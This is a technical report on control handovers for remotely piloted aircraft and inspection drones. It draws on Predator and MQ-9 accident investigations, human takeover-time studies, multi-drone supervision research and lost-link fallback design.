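The fading formula uses the old output only as a stored number, so the aircraft still has one controller. Fading delays the jump but doesn't prevent it, so if the new controller's throttle lever is at idle, the engine still ends up at idle. Fading also can't be applied to a fuel valve, which is either open or closed.

### Nogales, 2006

Early on 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was watching the Mexican border with a Predator B. The manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot. The control station at Sierra Vista, Arizona, had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from console 1 while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from console 2.

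Each console had a "condition lever". On the console that was flying the aircraft, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve, the middle position closed it, and the aft position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the iris and usually stood in the middle, which locked the iris. If control of the aircraft moved to the camera console with the lever in that position, the lever would command the engine to stop.

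The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in its *Brief of Accident* (2007) that the technician could not connect console 1 to the aircraft before take-off that night. He swapped the main processor cards of the two consoles, and both then worked, but the suspect card was now in the backup console. *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007) reports that few spare parts were available and that the consoles had locked up nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on this flight.

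The accident pilot began his second shift at 3:00. Shortly afterwards, a screen on console 1 went blank and came back with frozen data, so he decided to move to console 2. The checklist called for a pilot in each seat and for matching the levers on console 2 to those on console 1. CBP's procedures also had the technician act as co-pilot during the switch. None of this happened. The agent at console 2 left the control station, and the pilot later told investigators that he had been in a "hurry" and had not used the checklist or matched the levers. When he switched control, the condition lever on console 2 was in the middle position, so the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

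The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that the console's head-up display showed no engine data, because a camera operator does not need any. A lower screen showed the engine fault among several other warnings, in no order of urgency. A warning tone sounded, but every fault had the same tone, and the technician thought that the satellite link had dropped. The aircraft had switched that link off to save its battery after the engine stopped.

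According to the technician, the pilot then said console 2 had locked up as well. Recorded data later showed that the console was working. The crew switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure, in which it automatically climbs to 15,000 feet and flies a set route. The pilot said this was his own decision, but the technician said he had told the pilot to do it and had thrown the circuit breaker himself.

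The aircraft began the lost-link route, but it could not climb without an engine. Its software could not control the fuel valve, which stayed where the faulty handover had put it. The automatic ignition system worked only while the satellite link was on, and the crew had switched off the transmitter, which was the only remaining way for a pilot to reopen the valve. The NTSB concluded that if the pilot had quickly recognised the engine failure, he should have been able to restart the engine. His instructor came in from a hangar across the ramp and saw that the levers were wrong, but by then the aircraft had sunk below the transmitter's line of sight. It hit the ground at about 3:50, within 100 yards of a house, and nobody was hurt.

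The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the absence of an instructor. CBP had allowed him to fly only with an instructor present. He had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose consoles have no condition levers to match before a handover, and 27 on the Predator B. He had not completed the ground or flight training modules on handover procedures.

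A check that blocks the transfer while the levers do not match would have stopped this accident at the second step of the sequence. After the crash, the NTSB knew of a proposal for such a check, but CBP and General Atomics had not released enough detail for the NTSB to evaluate it. In July 2004, the engine of a Coast Guard Altair, a very similar aircraft, had already stopped after its crew switched positions in the same way, but that crew restarted it.

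The Nogales crash also shows that lost-link software should itself set every control it depends on, including the fuel valve, because software that keeps the last command also keeps any mistake in it.

### What the MIT analysis added

Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) re-examined the accident in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*. They used a classification scheme that traces an accident from the crew's unsafe acts, through the conditions and supervision behind them, to the organisations in charge. They criticised CBP for having no simulator in which pilots could practise emergencies and no immediate plan to fix the consoles after 16 lock-ups in five months. General Atomics had asked CBP to approve a pilot who had not finished his training. It was unclear how the government representatives who approved pilots divided responsibility.

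The MIT team argued that the NTSB had concentrated on operators' errors and missed these organisational causes. This is only partly fair, because most of the facts come from the NTSB's own brief, which listed the manufacturer's maintenance and CBP's weak oversight as contributing factors. The team also suggested that a higher lost-link altitude setting might have slowed the descent, but it is hard to see how it could have done so without engine power.

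Their analysis of the design is more useful. They classified the lever error as mode confusion because the lever's function changed when the console changed roles. They also identified a single-point failure, in which stopping the engine switched off the satellite link that the restart system needed. The restart system therefore failed when it was needed, and a reliability analysis could have found this from the design. They recommended a warning and a lockout for any transfer with mismatched controls, arguing that designers should expect operators to make mistakes. Experienced pilots made the same kind of error in later accidents, which supports this argument.

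### Throttles left at idle

On 22 August 2023, an MQ-9 was landing at Kanoya Air Base in Japan. Its pilot was a qualified instructor with more than 1,500 hours on the type. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives this sequence:

| Seconds after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft touches down and the pilot moves the throttle to idle |
| 3 | The command link fails; the software sets full power to take off again |
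| 12 | The aircraft leaves the runway |
| 18 | The link returns, and the engine follows the pilot's lever back to idle |
| 22 | The aircraft stalls: it is too slow for its wings to hold it up |
| 29 | The pilot pushes the throttle fully forward and pulls the nose up steeply |
| 33 | The aircraft hits the runway |

Control passed from the software to the pilot at 18 seconds only because a radio link recovered. Nobody requested the transfer, and nothing compared the software's full power with the pilot's idle setting. The board blamed the loss of the link and the crew's failure to follow standard practice, which was to push the throttle forward to match the software or switch off the ground transmitter. Both remedies depend on the crew acting correctly within seconds of an alarm. Under a safer rule, a returning link would only let the pilot request control, and the software would keep flying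 until the pilot accepts and the throttle matches.

A planned handover can fail in the same way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* describes a take-off on 11 February 2024 in which the automatic system set full power while the pilot left the throttle at idle, against the checklist. He switched off the automatic system 21 seconds after take-off, and the engine lost power. He began to move the throttle 22 seconds later, and the aircraft crashed almost immediately. A simulator test indicated that he could probably have saved it by acting within 18 seconds. A block on mismatched transfers would have kept the automatic system in control until he had moved the throttle.

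The third case, like Nogales, began with a frozen console. On 8 March 2016, console 1 of an MQ-1B locked up and the crew lost the link in both directions. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) found that they switched to console 2, where the throttle was at idle and the autopilot was set to hold airspeed. The link came back, but about five seconds later the link carrying the aircraft's status to the ground failed again. The crew thought the link was down in both directions and the aircraft was flying its emergency route, but it was still following the commands from console 2. With the throttle at idle, the aircraft could hold its airspeed only by descending, and it descended until it hit the ground.

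The crews in the two frozen-console accidents needed to take opposite actions. At Nogales, the crew switched off a working command link and lost their chance to restart the engine. In 2016, switching the link off would probably have saved the aircraft, because the emergency route would have replaced the idle command. A crew cannot choose correctly without knowing whether the aircraft is receiving its commands, so a station that receives no status from the aircraft should automatically stop transmitting. An instructor in the room is no substitute for this automatic cutoff. The instructor's absence was part of the probable cause at Nogales, but in 2016 the investigators found that an unscheduled instructor had added to the confusion.

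### Reverse thrust after gaining control

The U.S. Air Force often uses one crew near the runway for take-off and landing and another, far away, for the mission, so a normal flight includes handovers between control stations. On 24 November 2015, an MQ-9A's generator failed and the mission crew diverted it to a closer base. According to the Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the landing crew there took control at about 14,000 feet, and the mission crew immediately saw "beta" on their display. Beta reverses the propeller's thrust, normally to slow the aircraft on the ground.

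The aircraft slowed to about 75 knots and stalled. The landing crew typed "take it back" in a chat window, but the aircraft had already lost its link. It fell about 8,000 feet in under a minute with neither crew in control. When the mission crew regained control by satellite, all three flight control units had failed, and the crew deliberately crashed the aircraft in an unpopulated area. The landing crew then wrote that "all of our detent calibrations were set wrong". This type of console can fly both the MQ-1 and the MQ-9, and the crew had not set up its throttle for the MQ-9. The board could not interview the landing crew, but their message is consistent with the aircraft's behaviour.

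Comparing lever positions would not have caught this fault, because the lever may have been in the right place while the console translated its position into the wrong command. Before the aircraft accepts a new controller, the receiving console has to send the thrust it would command, and the aircraft has to compare this with its present thrust.

An accident in Nevada on 5 December 2012 shows that a comparison at a single lever position is not enough either. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that a crew had set up a console incorrectly when changing it from the MQ-1 to the MQ-9, and that the next pilot had not run the configuration checklists before taking control. As a result, the throttle commanded reverse thrust at every position except fully forward. The fault stayed hidden until the pilot switched off the autopilot's altitude hold during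 the transit. He mistook the loss of speed for an engine problem, let the aircraft slow further and stalled it.

The pilot should therefore move the lever through its whole range before the transfer, while software checks the resulting commands without the aircraft executing them. In the Nevada case, a fixed reversal period, such as one minute, might have run out before the fault appeared. It is better to end the period once the new controller has successfully used every control it has received. As the 2015 accident showed, the old controller may see the fault first, so it should be able to take control back without waiting for a request. To prevent two crews from repeatedly taking control from each other, the aircraft could allow this only once per handover.

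### Failures that only happened near a handover

On 17 August 2017, an MQ-1B pitched up and then down into a rolling dive 27 seconds after a mission crew had taken control. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* traced the dive to an electrical cable, not the handover. The cable's failure cut power to the left tail surface, which moved to its limit. Both crews had confirmed that the handover worked, though the pilot was overdue for practice in gaining control and an instructor was present for that reason. The launch crew, still receiving video, tried to take control back and failed.

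An investigator can tell the two kinds of accident apart by asking whether the same fault would have brought the aircraft down if nobody had transferred control. Here it would have, so no handover rule could have prevented the crash. The applicable requirement is EASA's rule for SAIL V and VI that no single failure may be catastrophic.

The 2020 lever mix-up at Syracuse, New York, also did not happen during a handover. The pilot of an MQ-9 confused the condition lever with another lever on the same console and cut off the engine's fuel. The U.S. Air Force found that an operator in the Seychelles had also shut down an MQ-9's engine, on 4 April 2012, by moving the condition lever to the fuel cut-off position. In both cases the person who already had control moved the wrong lever or moved it too far, so matching would not have helped. The remedy is to require a second, deliberate action before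 the fuel valve closes in flight. This would also have prevented the Nogales shutdown, where nobody meant to stop the engine.

The crash of an MQ-9 in Nevada on 7 June 2016 was a handover failure, even though the transfer itself worked. AVweb's *Reaper Spins While Pilot Runs Checklist* reports that the pilot was confused about the autopilot's mode immediately after receiving the aircraft from the launch crew. He disconnected the autopilot and continued the handover checklist, leaving the nose 9.5 degrees up at 30% power. The aircraft stalled, then entered a spin when he added full power. The U.S. Air Force board blamed his decision to put the checklist first and his missing the stall warnings. Finishing a checklist after the transfer distracts the new controller from flying, so every item except the confirmation should be completed before the transfer, while the old controller is still flying.

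### When there is no time

Crews may skip checks to save time in an emergency, though they often have more time than they believe. At Nogales, the autopilot was holding altitude, speed and heading when the console froze, so the pilot could probably have taken a few minutes over the checklist. In the 2015 accident, 77 minutes passed between the generator warning and the handover. The mission crew took about 50 of those minutes to reach the official who arranged the transfer, although the aircraft had been only 20 minutes from the landing crew. Skipping the calibration check did not make up for any of that delay.

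In other cases, a slow handover is dangerous. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of an MQ-9A lost on 12 December 2014 found that the aircraft's generator had failed and its batteries had run out on the way to the emergency landing crew. A long handover procedure at the end of such a flight could cause the loss of the aircraft. Crews should therefore complete the slowest manual checks, such as setting up and testing a console, before anyone needs it, and keep the backup station ready throughout the flight. Software can compare the controllers' outputs in a fraction of a second.

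A lockout can also block a transfer that is needed. If console 1 has frozen, its lever positions may be unreadable, and a system that compares the two consoles will then block every transfer. Comparing console 2 with the aircraft's actual settings avoids this as long as the aircraft can report them. If it cannot, the fallback should fly the aircraft. The pilot must also be able to override the lockout with a second deliberate action, because there may be a good reason to close the fuel valve, such as an engine fire.

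A bumpless transfer continues what the old controller was doing, which is unsafe when the operator is taking over to correct that controller's mistake. If the inspection drone is heading for a crane at 15 m/s on its automatic transit and the operator takes over with the sticks centred, braking at 5 m/s² stops it in 22.5 metres. If the software instead fades out the old speed over five seconds to make the transfer smooth, the braking falls to 3 m/s² and the drone needs 37.5 metres. The company therefore needs one takeover command for planned handovers, which matches outputs, and another for emergencies, which stops the drone first and lets the operator adjust the settings once it is hovering. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so its emergency command has to put it into a safe climb or turn instead. With either type of drone, the emergency command helps only if the operator reacts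 in time.

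## The person who must take over

To take over from software, an operator has to notice that something needs attention, understand what is happening, decide what to do and then do it. The command link adds a delay of its own:

takeover time = notice + understand + decide + act + link delay

After ten minutes of watching the software fly, an operator who gets an alert has to notice and understand what is happening while the drone keeps moving, whereas a pilot who had been flying by hand would already have done most of that.

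### Why watching slows the operator down

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley, who developed the concept, divided it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. Flying manually maintains this awareness because the pilot has to read the aircraft's response to every stick movement. Watching an automated flight demands much less. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research on how people who supervise automation become complacent and less vigilant, and how their minds wander. They may then struggle to understand the system or take back manual control when it goes wrong. Distance adds a potentially hazardous delay while a remote operator works out what has happened, according to *Updating our understanding of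 situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a review that deals with driverless vehicles.

The inspection company's operators watch about 10,000 transits a year. If nearly all of them go to plan, the operators learn from experience that looking away is harmless. The design of the job can make this better or worse. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, most of them NASA researchers, points out that a much-cited report by the psychologist Paul Fitts called people poor passive monitors, not poor monitors in general. The company could give its operators something to do during the transit, such as checking the battery against the plan at every fifth pylon, though this uses up some of the time the automation was supposed to save.

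Workload and timing can keep a monitor from catching a fault soon enough, even without boredom. Neogi and colleagues describe a computer simulation of a delivery service with five vehicles and 60 flights in a day, in which one vehicle's battery had degraded. The researchers varied who had which information and when the checks took place, and no arrangement detected the fault perfectly. The simulated workers were programs that cannot get bored, but when they were busy, they made the check too late for it to help.

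Remote operators also lack cues that a pilot on board has. Roos, Reuber and Roessingh worked through complete flights with military drone pilots for a NATO working group and asked what could go wrong in each phase (*Human Factors Implications of RPA Flight in Non-Segregated Airspace*, 2014). A crew that cannot feel the aircraft move notices manoeuvres late, and its camera gives only a narrow view of the surroundings. Crews therefore depend on the mode display even more than pilots of manned aircraft do. This method identifies possible failures without measuring how often they happen, but some have certainly happened. The Nogales pilot, for example, saw his aircraft losing height and did not know that its engine had stopped.

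Roos and colleagues paid particular attention to mode confusion. The command link can drop too briefly for the crew to notice but still trigger a change of mode, leaving the crew mistaken about the aircraft's state. They also analysed unintended take-off, which had destroyed at least one drone. In their reconstruction, which is their own interpretation and not the accident report's, an operator preparing the control station to connect to a second aircraft selects a mode that makes full engine power available. The link to the first aircraft is still open, so that aircraft takes off.

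The danger on the inspection flight is greatest beside the pylon. Suppose satellite reception weakens there and the flight controller drops from position hold to direct stick control while the operator is moving the drone towards an insulator at 1 m/s. The operator releases the sticks and expects the drone to stop, but it levels out and coasts. If a conductor is 1.5 metres ahead, the operator has about a second and a half to notice that the mode has changed and pull back.

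Link delay affects more than the start of the takeover. Suppose the operator is steering towards a point and commands a speed equal to k times the remaining distance x, but the drone's response to any error arrives τ seconds late because the video and the command both take time to travel. Then

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

and the drone settles without swinging back and forth only if kτ is at most about 0.37. With a round-trip delay of half a second, k has to stay below 0.74 per second, so the operator should correct a 1-metre error at no more than about 0.7 m/s. The on-board path loop in the earlier example used a constant of 1 per second. An operator who corrected as briskly would overshoot, and above about 3.1 per second each swing would be larger than the last. An operator who has just taken over and is worried about a nearby wire is likely to correct too hard.

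### Measured times

Few experiments measure drone takeovers directly. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how a drone should ask a person to take over when they wrote *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024). The closest measurement with professional pilots comes from a NASA simulation of traffic avoidance.

Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, recruited 15 active-duty drone pilots who averaged about 1,700 hours on unmanned aircraft. Each flew three 40-minute scenarios in simulated Californian airspace, controlling one, three or five aircraft modelled on the MQ-9 Reaper. The pilots sent the aircraft on surveillance tasks while software warned them of other traffic. Six times per scenario, a scripted aircraft came into conflict with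 one of theirs. The average time from the alert to the pilot's first avoidance command was 12.1 seconds with one aircraft, 15.0 with three and 15.2 with five.

These were not full takeovers. The pilots were awake, busy with the aircraft and expecting conflicts, so they responded faster than an operator whose mind had wandered would. But most alerts left enough time to talk to air traffic control before turning, so the pilots had little reason to hurry. They also typed or dragged new headings and altitudes on a screen, which takes longer than moving a stick. Even so, 12 seconds is close to the time in one real event, the Kanoya accident, where the pilot pushed the throttle 11 seconds after the link returned.

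An average is also a poor basis for a safety limit, since about half of all responses may be slower. The standard error that Monk and colleagues report for one aircraft, 0.65 seconds, implies that individual pilots' average response times had a standard deviation of about 2.5 seconds. If those averages follow a bell curve, one pilot in twenty averages more than 16 seconds, and some single responses take even longer.

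Gundappa and colleagues tested whether people make the right decision. They showed 400 online participants, who needed no flying experience, videos of a simulated drone that flew by itself for 20 to 30 seconds and then got into trouble, for example in strong wind at high altitude. After a 10-second alert, participants had 7 seconds to click one of six actions, such as "go down" or "land immediately". They took about 3 seconds on average, whatever the type of alert.

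People who heard only beeps chose a correct action 49% of the time. Highlighting the relevant icons on the display raised this to 51%, and adding a spoken reason raised it to 57%. When the researchers excluded seven of the 20 scenarios, the figures were 49%, 57% and 68%. In five of the seven, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle ahead, and many participants chose to land where landing was impossible. The researchers excluded these scenarios because they wanted to know whether the alert had drawn attention to the problem, and it had. For safety, the excluded scenarios matter as much as the rest, because participants understood the problem and still chose badly. The 57% across all 20 scenarios is therefore the better estimate of how an alert with a spoken reason performs, at least among untrained people.

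The researchers suggested that 5 seconds might be enough for the decision. That could be enough time for a click, but the participants had already had 10 seconds to study the display, had no other task, and did not have to fly the drone afterwards.

Driving research has better definitions and more data than drone research, so this section uses it to fill gaps. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, follows an international standard in defining takeover time as the time from the start of the takeover request to the start of manual driving. The time budget is how long the system gives the driver to take over. In the simulator study *Highly automated driving*, drivers had a budget of 8 seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. Gundappa and colleagues describe an experiment by Christian Gold's group that compared budgets of 5 and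 7 seconds. Drivers reacted faster with the shorter budget but drove worse afterwards. A quick reaction can therefore mean that the person acted without first understanding the situation.

### Metres travelled before the drone stops

If a drone flies at speed v, the operator or software takes t seconds to respond, and the brakes slow it at a, it stops after

d = v t + v² / (2a)

At the transit speed of 15 m/s and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the drone travels 22.5 metres while braking. The rest of the stopping distance depends on the response time.

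| Who or what responds | Response time | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| On-board software (illustrative) | 0.2 s | 25.5 m |
| Operator, as EASA's sample calculation assumes | 1 s | 37.5 m |
| Driver who uses the whole 8-second budget | 8 s | 142.5 m |
| Drone pilot with one aircraft (Monk and colleagues) | 12.1 s | 204 m |
| Drone pilot with five aircraft (Monk and colleagues) | 15.2 s | 251 m |

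The one-second reaction time comes from EASA's worked example of how to size the contingency volume. The example adds 3 metres for satellite-navigation error, 3 for imprecise position holding and 1 for map error, then the distance flown during the reaction time and the distance needed to stop. For the inspection drone, the total is 3 + 3 + 1 + 15 + 22.5 = 44.5 metres, so the company's 60-metre margin is more than enough by this calculation. If the reaction time were the 12.1 seconds that the NASA pilots needed, the margin would have to be 211 metres.

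EASA sets these values as defaults, which an operator may replace with others supported by evidence, and it accepts a shorter time if the response is fully automatic, as with a geofence that stops the drone at a boundary. One second is reasonable for a pilot who is already watching the drone with both thumbs on the sticks and only has to recognise the problem and react. It may also be realistic during the close inspection. At 1 m/s, an operator who reacts within a second stops the drone in 1.1 metres, short of a conductor 1.5 metres away, whereas one who takes three seconds needs 3.1 metres. During the transit, the operator also has to notice and understand the problem, and the one-second figure leaves out these slower steps.

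Slowing down is a poor remedy. The drone would have to fly at about 4 m/s for a 12.1-second response to fit inside 60 metres, including the 7 metres for errors, and the outbound transit would then take nearly half an hour, almost the whole flight. The company could instead rely on the operator only for problems that develop slowly. The 10-degree drift described earlier leaves 23 seconds, which is long enough for an average pilot in the NASA study. A sudden turn out of the corridor leaves 2 or 3 seconds, so software has to start the braking, and the operator can take over once the drone is hovering.

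### One operator, many drones

Companies want each operator to look after several drones, because labour is a large part of the cost of a flight. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a ratio called fan-out:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a drone does useful work on each instruction, and interaction time is how much of the operator's attention the instruction takes. A delivery drone that works for ten minutes on each minute of attention has a fan-out of ten. That figure assumes the drones need attention one at a time. If their requests arrive at random, even with four drones about 30% of requests come while the operator is busy with another drone. Gusts and satellite-navigation failures cause more overlapping requests because they affect several drones at once.

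Monk and colleagues measured the effect of such competing demands. When two of a pilot's aircraft came into conflict at the same moment, the pilot usually dealt first with the one already selected on the display. The response for the other took 29.9 seconds, about twice as long as when it was the only one in conflict. A drone flying at 15 m/s would cover 448 metres in that time. The number of aircraft mattered much less, as response times differed by only 0.2 seconds between three aircraft and five. The pilots mostly kept a safe distance from other traffic in all conditions, but their surveillance work suffered.

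*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* reports a similar limit, with participants finding three drones fairly manageable and more than six difficult. One reason is that any two drones can get in each other's way, and the number of pairs rises from 3 with three drones to 15 with six and 105 with fifteen. Participants coped better when they directed teams of drones instead of single ones. Operators who saw mock-up displays for ten vehicles at NASA's Langley Research Center said the amount of information would reduce their attention to everything else, according to Aerospace America. The researchers concluded that going from four to ten vehicles would fundamentally change the task. One consultant took this as evidence for a limit of four, but Michael Politowicz, a co-author of the Langley research, warned that the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

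Xu and colleagues tested this more closely with six pilots who used their FleetScape display to supervise simulated building inspections. They froze the simulation three times in each session, hid the display and asked the pilots questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. The table gives the results for each fleet size.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on drone status and safety (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
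| Score on mission progress (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots lost track of the drones' safety much sooner than they lost track of the work. Total output kept rising, from about 200 points with five drones to 480 with fifteen, so a company that judged operators by output would see no reason to stop at five. Larger fleets also had more satellite-navigation failures, so the study cannot separate the effect of more drones from the effect of more failures.

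The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from a study by Oregon State University and the delivery company Wing. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had pilots supervise simulated deliveries over an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas, with 25 to 30 drones in the air at a time in one session and 80 to 100 in another. Each hour, crewed aircraft passed through the area and a change in the weather required the pilots to pause operations. Workload, estimated from body sensors and eye trackers, stayed mostly in the normal range and did not differ significantly between conditions. Adams and colleagues concluded that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse.

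That claim is too strong because the data for the large fleet come from six pilots, and a study that small can easily miss a real difference. Every pilot flew the large fleet second, so practice could have hidden an effect. The number of drones tripled while the number of scripted problems stayed the same, but in real service more drones would normally produce more faults. Workload is also an incomplete measure. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), operators' accuracy fell when their swarm suddenly grew by eight drones, although their workload showed no clear change.

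The study does show, more narrowly, that Wing's pilots almost never have to fly a drone. They watch the airspace and, if necessary, pause the whole operation, which takes the same effort for 30 drones as for 100. Research presented at a NASA working group's meeting in July 2025 fits this explanation. DroneLife reports that communication demands affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a simulation that measured communication delays when one person supervised three aircraft, but it gives no results.

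At the other extreme, the inspection company's drones need 14 minutes of manual control in each 30-minute flight, so one operator could serve at most two drones, and only if their visits to the pylons never overlapped. Even then, the operator would spend 28 of every 30 minutes flying one or the other drone by hand, unable to watch both.

### Displays and alerts that shorten the takeover

A mode display has to show the operator which controller is in charge without making them search several screens. Roos and colleagues suggested a visual or audible signal, such as a clear announcement of the new mode, when a dropped link triggers a mode change. In FleetScape, a drone under manual control has the same yellow marker on the map and the 3D model, and the status board and control panel show the mode in words. An early version also automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it.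 Pilots complained that they lost sight of the rest of the fleet, so the designers replaced this with a gentler zoom. The pilots liked the revised display, but Xu and colleagues did not compare it with another display or count mode errors, so nobody knows yet whether it prevents mode confusion.

Graded alerts have better evidence behind them. In the NASA simulation, a yellow alert meant that the pilot had to act but had time to call air traffic control first. A red one required immediate action. Coloured bands showed which headings and altitudes would lead to a conflict, yellow if it was 25 to 55 seconds away and red if it was closer. This is why pilots who needed 12 to 15 seconds could still keep their distance. The same reasoning gives a minimum warning time for the inspection drone:

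warning time = response time + v / (2a)

When the drone is flying at 15 m/s, a pilot with the average response time of 12.1 seconds needs 13.6 seconds of warning, and the slowest pilot in twenty needs about 18. Software can give that much warning of a draining battery, rising wind or an approaching aircraft, but seldom of a sudden sensor failure.

Gundappa and colleagues found that participants were no faster with spoken alerts in fragments, such as "Strong wind! High altitude!", than with a full sentence. They had expected the fragments to work better because they take 2.1 seconds to say instead of 3.2. Participants were also slightly less accurate with the fragments, though that difference could be chance. Highlighting each icon only as the voice mentioned it did not help either. It is better to show all the relevant readings at once and state the reason in a plain sentence. The alert should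 also show which responses are possible, since many participants overlooked the icon indicating that they could not land.

A vibrating device can alert an operator who is looking elsewhere. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people who supervised ground and air vehicles rated their awareness higher with vibration alerts, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual alerts only, and their workload did not rise. These are self-ratings, so whether vibration alerts also help operators take over sooner remains to be tested.

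Planned takeovers don't need this warning time, because the drone is already hovering when the request comes. If the operator takes thirty seconds to prepare, the drone uses only thirty seconds of battery.

### When a requirement may count on a person

Operators can cause delay and error, but Neogi and colleagues argue that people also rescue flights from events that nobody planned for. They cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases the pilots had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. In roughly a quarter of the incidents, then, pilots had to improvise a response to a malfunction. Software that only carries out approved responses would have had no suitable response. Even at Nogales, an instructor who walked in from a hangar saw that the levers were wrong,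 though too late.

The figures cover only successful rescues, so they do not show how often pilots faced similar malfunctions and failed. Neogi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have little data on how people succeed, and they write mainly about electric passenger aircraft, many of them with a pilot on board who can feel and hear what the aircraft is doing. Their argument is still a good reason to let a capable person intervene, but whether a safety case may assume that the person will succeed is a separate question.

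Neogi and colleagues write that pilots need enough time, situation awareness and skill to deal with a fault, and that designers may not be able to rely on them if any of these is missing. The inspection company can turn each condition into a test. The warning time has to exceed the response time of nearly all its operators, measured on its own equipment after a realistic period of monitoring. The display has to show what the operator needs to make the decision, and the operator has to have practised that takeover recently. If nobody responds, the drone must still be able to reach a safe state by itself.

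Even then, the company should not rely on the operator alone to correct handover errors. At SAIL IV, under the illustrative handover budget worked out earlier, the flight has to recover from 99.75% of them. Untrained participants with the best alert in Gundappa's study chose correctly 57% of the time. Trained operators should do far better, but an operator who corrects 95% of errors still leaves 5% uncorrected, twenty times the 0.25% allowed. If software independently corrects 95% of the remainder, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% go uncorrected, which just meets the target. This multiplication is valid only if the operator and the software fail for different reasons, so it would not hold if a faulty position sensor fed wrong data to both the software and the operator's display.

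This calculation cannot include unforeseen events, because nobody can measure how well operators handle a problem nobody has imagined. The company can keep the operator able to intervene in such cases but claim no credit for it. Any credit it claims for foreseen problems applies only while the command link works, because without it the operator can neither see the problem nor send a command.

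## Flying on after the radio link, navigation or a sensor fails

A drone's software needs a plan for losing the command link, which engineers call lost-link logic. The plan sets out how the software detects the failure, how long it waits for the link to recover, which fallback it then starts, and who has control once the link is back. The drone needs similar plans for losing satellite positioning, obstacle sensing, a motor or the operator.

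### Detecting a lost link

A drone can detect a lost radio link only by the absence of commands, and it keeps executing the last command until a timeout expires. For this reason, *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, recommends a short timeout. In the stopping-distance calculation, the timeout, T, replaces the operator's response time.

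If the link drops while the operator is moving the inspection drone at 1 m/s towards a conductor 1.5 metres away, any timeout longer than 1.4 seconds ends in a collision. The drone needs the last 0.1 metres to stop, braking at 5 m/s².

A short timeout is also triggered by dropouts that would have ended by themselves. Suppose the link drops ten times during the close inspection, for 0.3 seconds on average, and the share of dropouts longer than T is e^(−T/0.3).

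| Timeout | Distance travelled | False alarms per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.6 m | 1.9 |
| 1.0 s | 1.1 m | 0.4 |
| 1.4 s | 1.5 m | 0.1 |

If a false alarm only makes the drone hover for a moment, the company can tolerate two per inspection and choose the shortest timeout. The drone would finish few inspections if every alarm sent it home, so the software should respond quickly with a mild action and wait before doing anything drastic.

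A link can also fail in one direction only. *Plane Failsafe Function*, which covers winged aircraft flown with ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, describes a setting that starts the fallback when the radio reports that the ground station is no longer receiving the aircraft's status, even if commands still arrive. Under such a rule, the MQ-1B that crashed in 2016 would have flown its emergency route instead of following commands from a console with its throttle at idle.

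### Waiting, then choosing

For most failures, PX4 holds position for a set number of seconds before it starts the chosen action. The operator can cancel the action during this time by selecting another mode, but moving the sticks has no effect. When the radio link drops, ArduPilot makes a winged aircraft circle, partly because turning may point its antenna in a better direction. If the link stays down, the aircraft flies back to its launch point.

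The battery limits how long a drone can wait:

longest wait = battery time left − time to return and land − reserve

If the inspection drone's battery lasts 36 minutes, the company keeps 4 in reserve and the return takes 8, a drone that loses its link at minute 15 can wait 9 minutes before turning back. At minute 22, when the close work ends, it can wait only 2. A 5 m/s headwind would lengthen the return to 12 minutes at the same airspeed, so the drone would have to leave by minute 20, before the close work is finished. A fixed waiting time cannot suit all these cases. PX4 can make a similar comparison throughout the flight and start the return when the remaining battery time falls to the time needed. But if nobody has entered the battery's capacity and the battery does not report its own remaining time, this function never starts, and PX4 gives no warning.

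The choice of action depends on what still works.

| Action | What it needs | Main danger on the inspection flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | a good position estimate | the battery runs down; a position error moves the drone into the wires |
| Return | position, the location of home, enough battery | the drone climbs into a cable or leaves its corridor |
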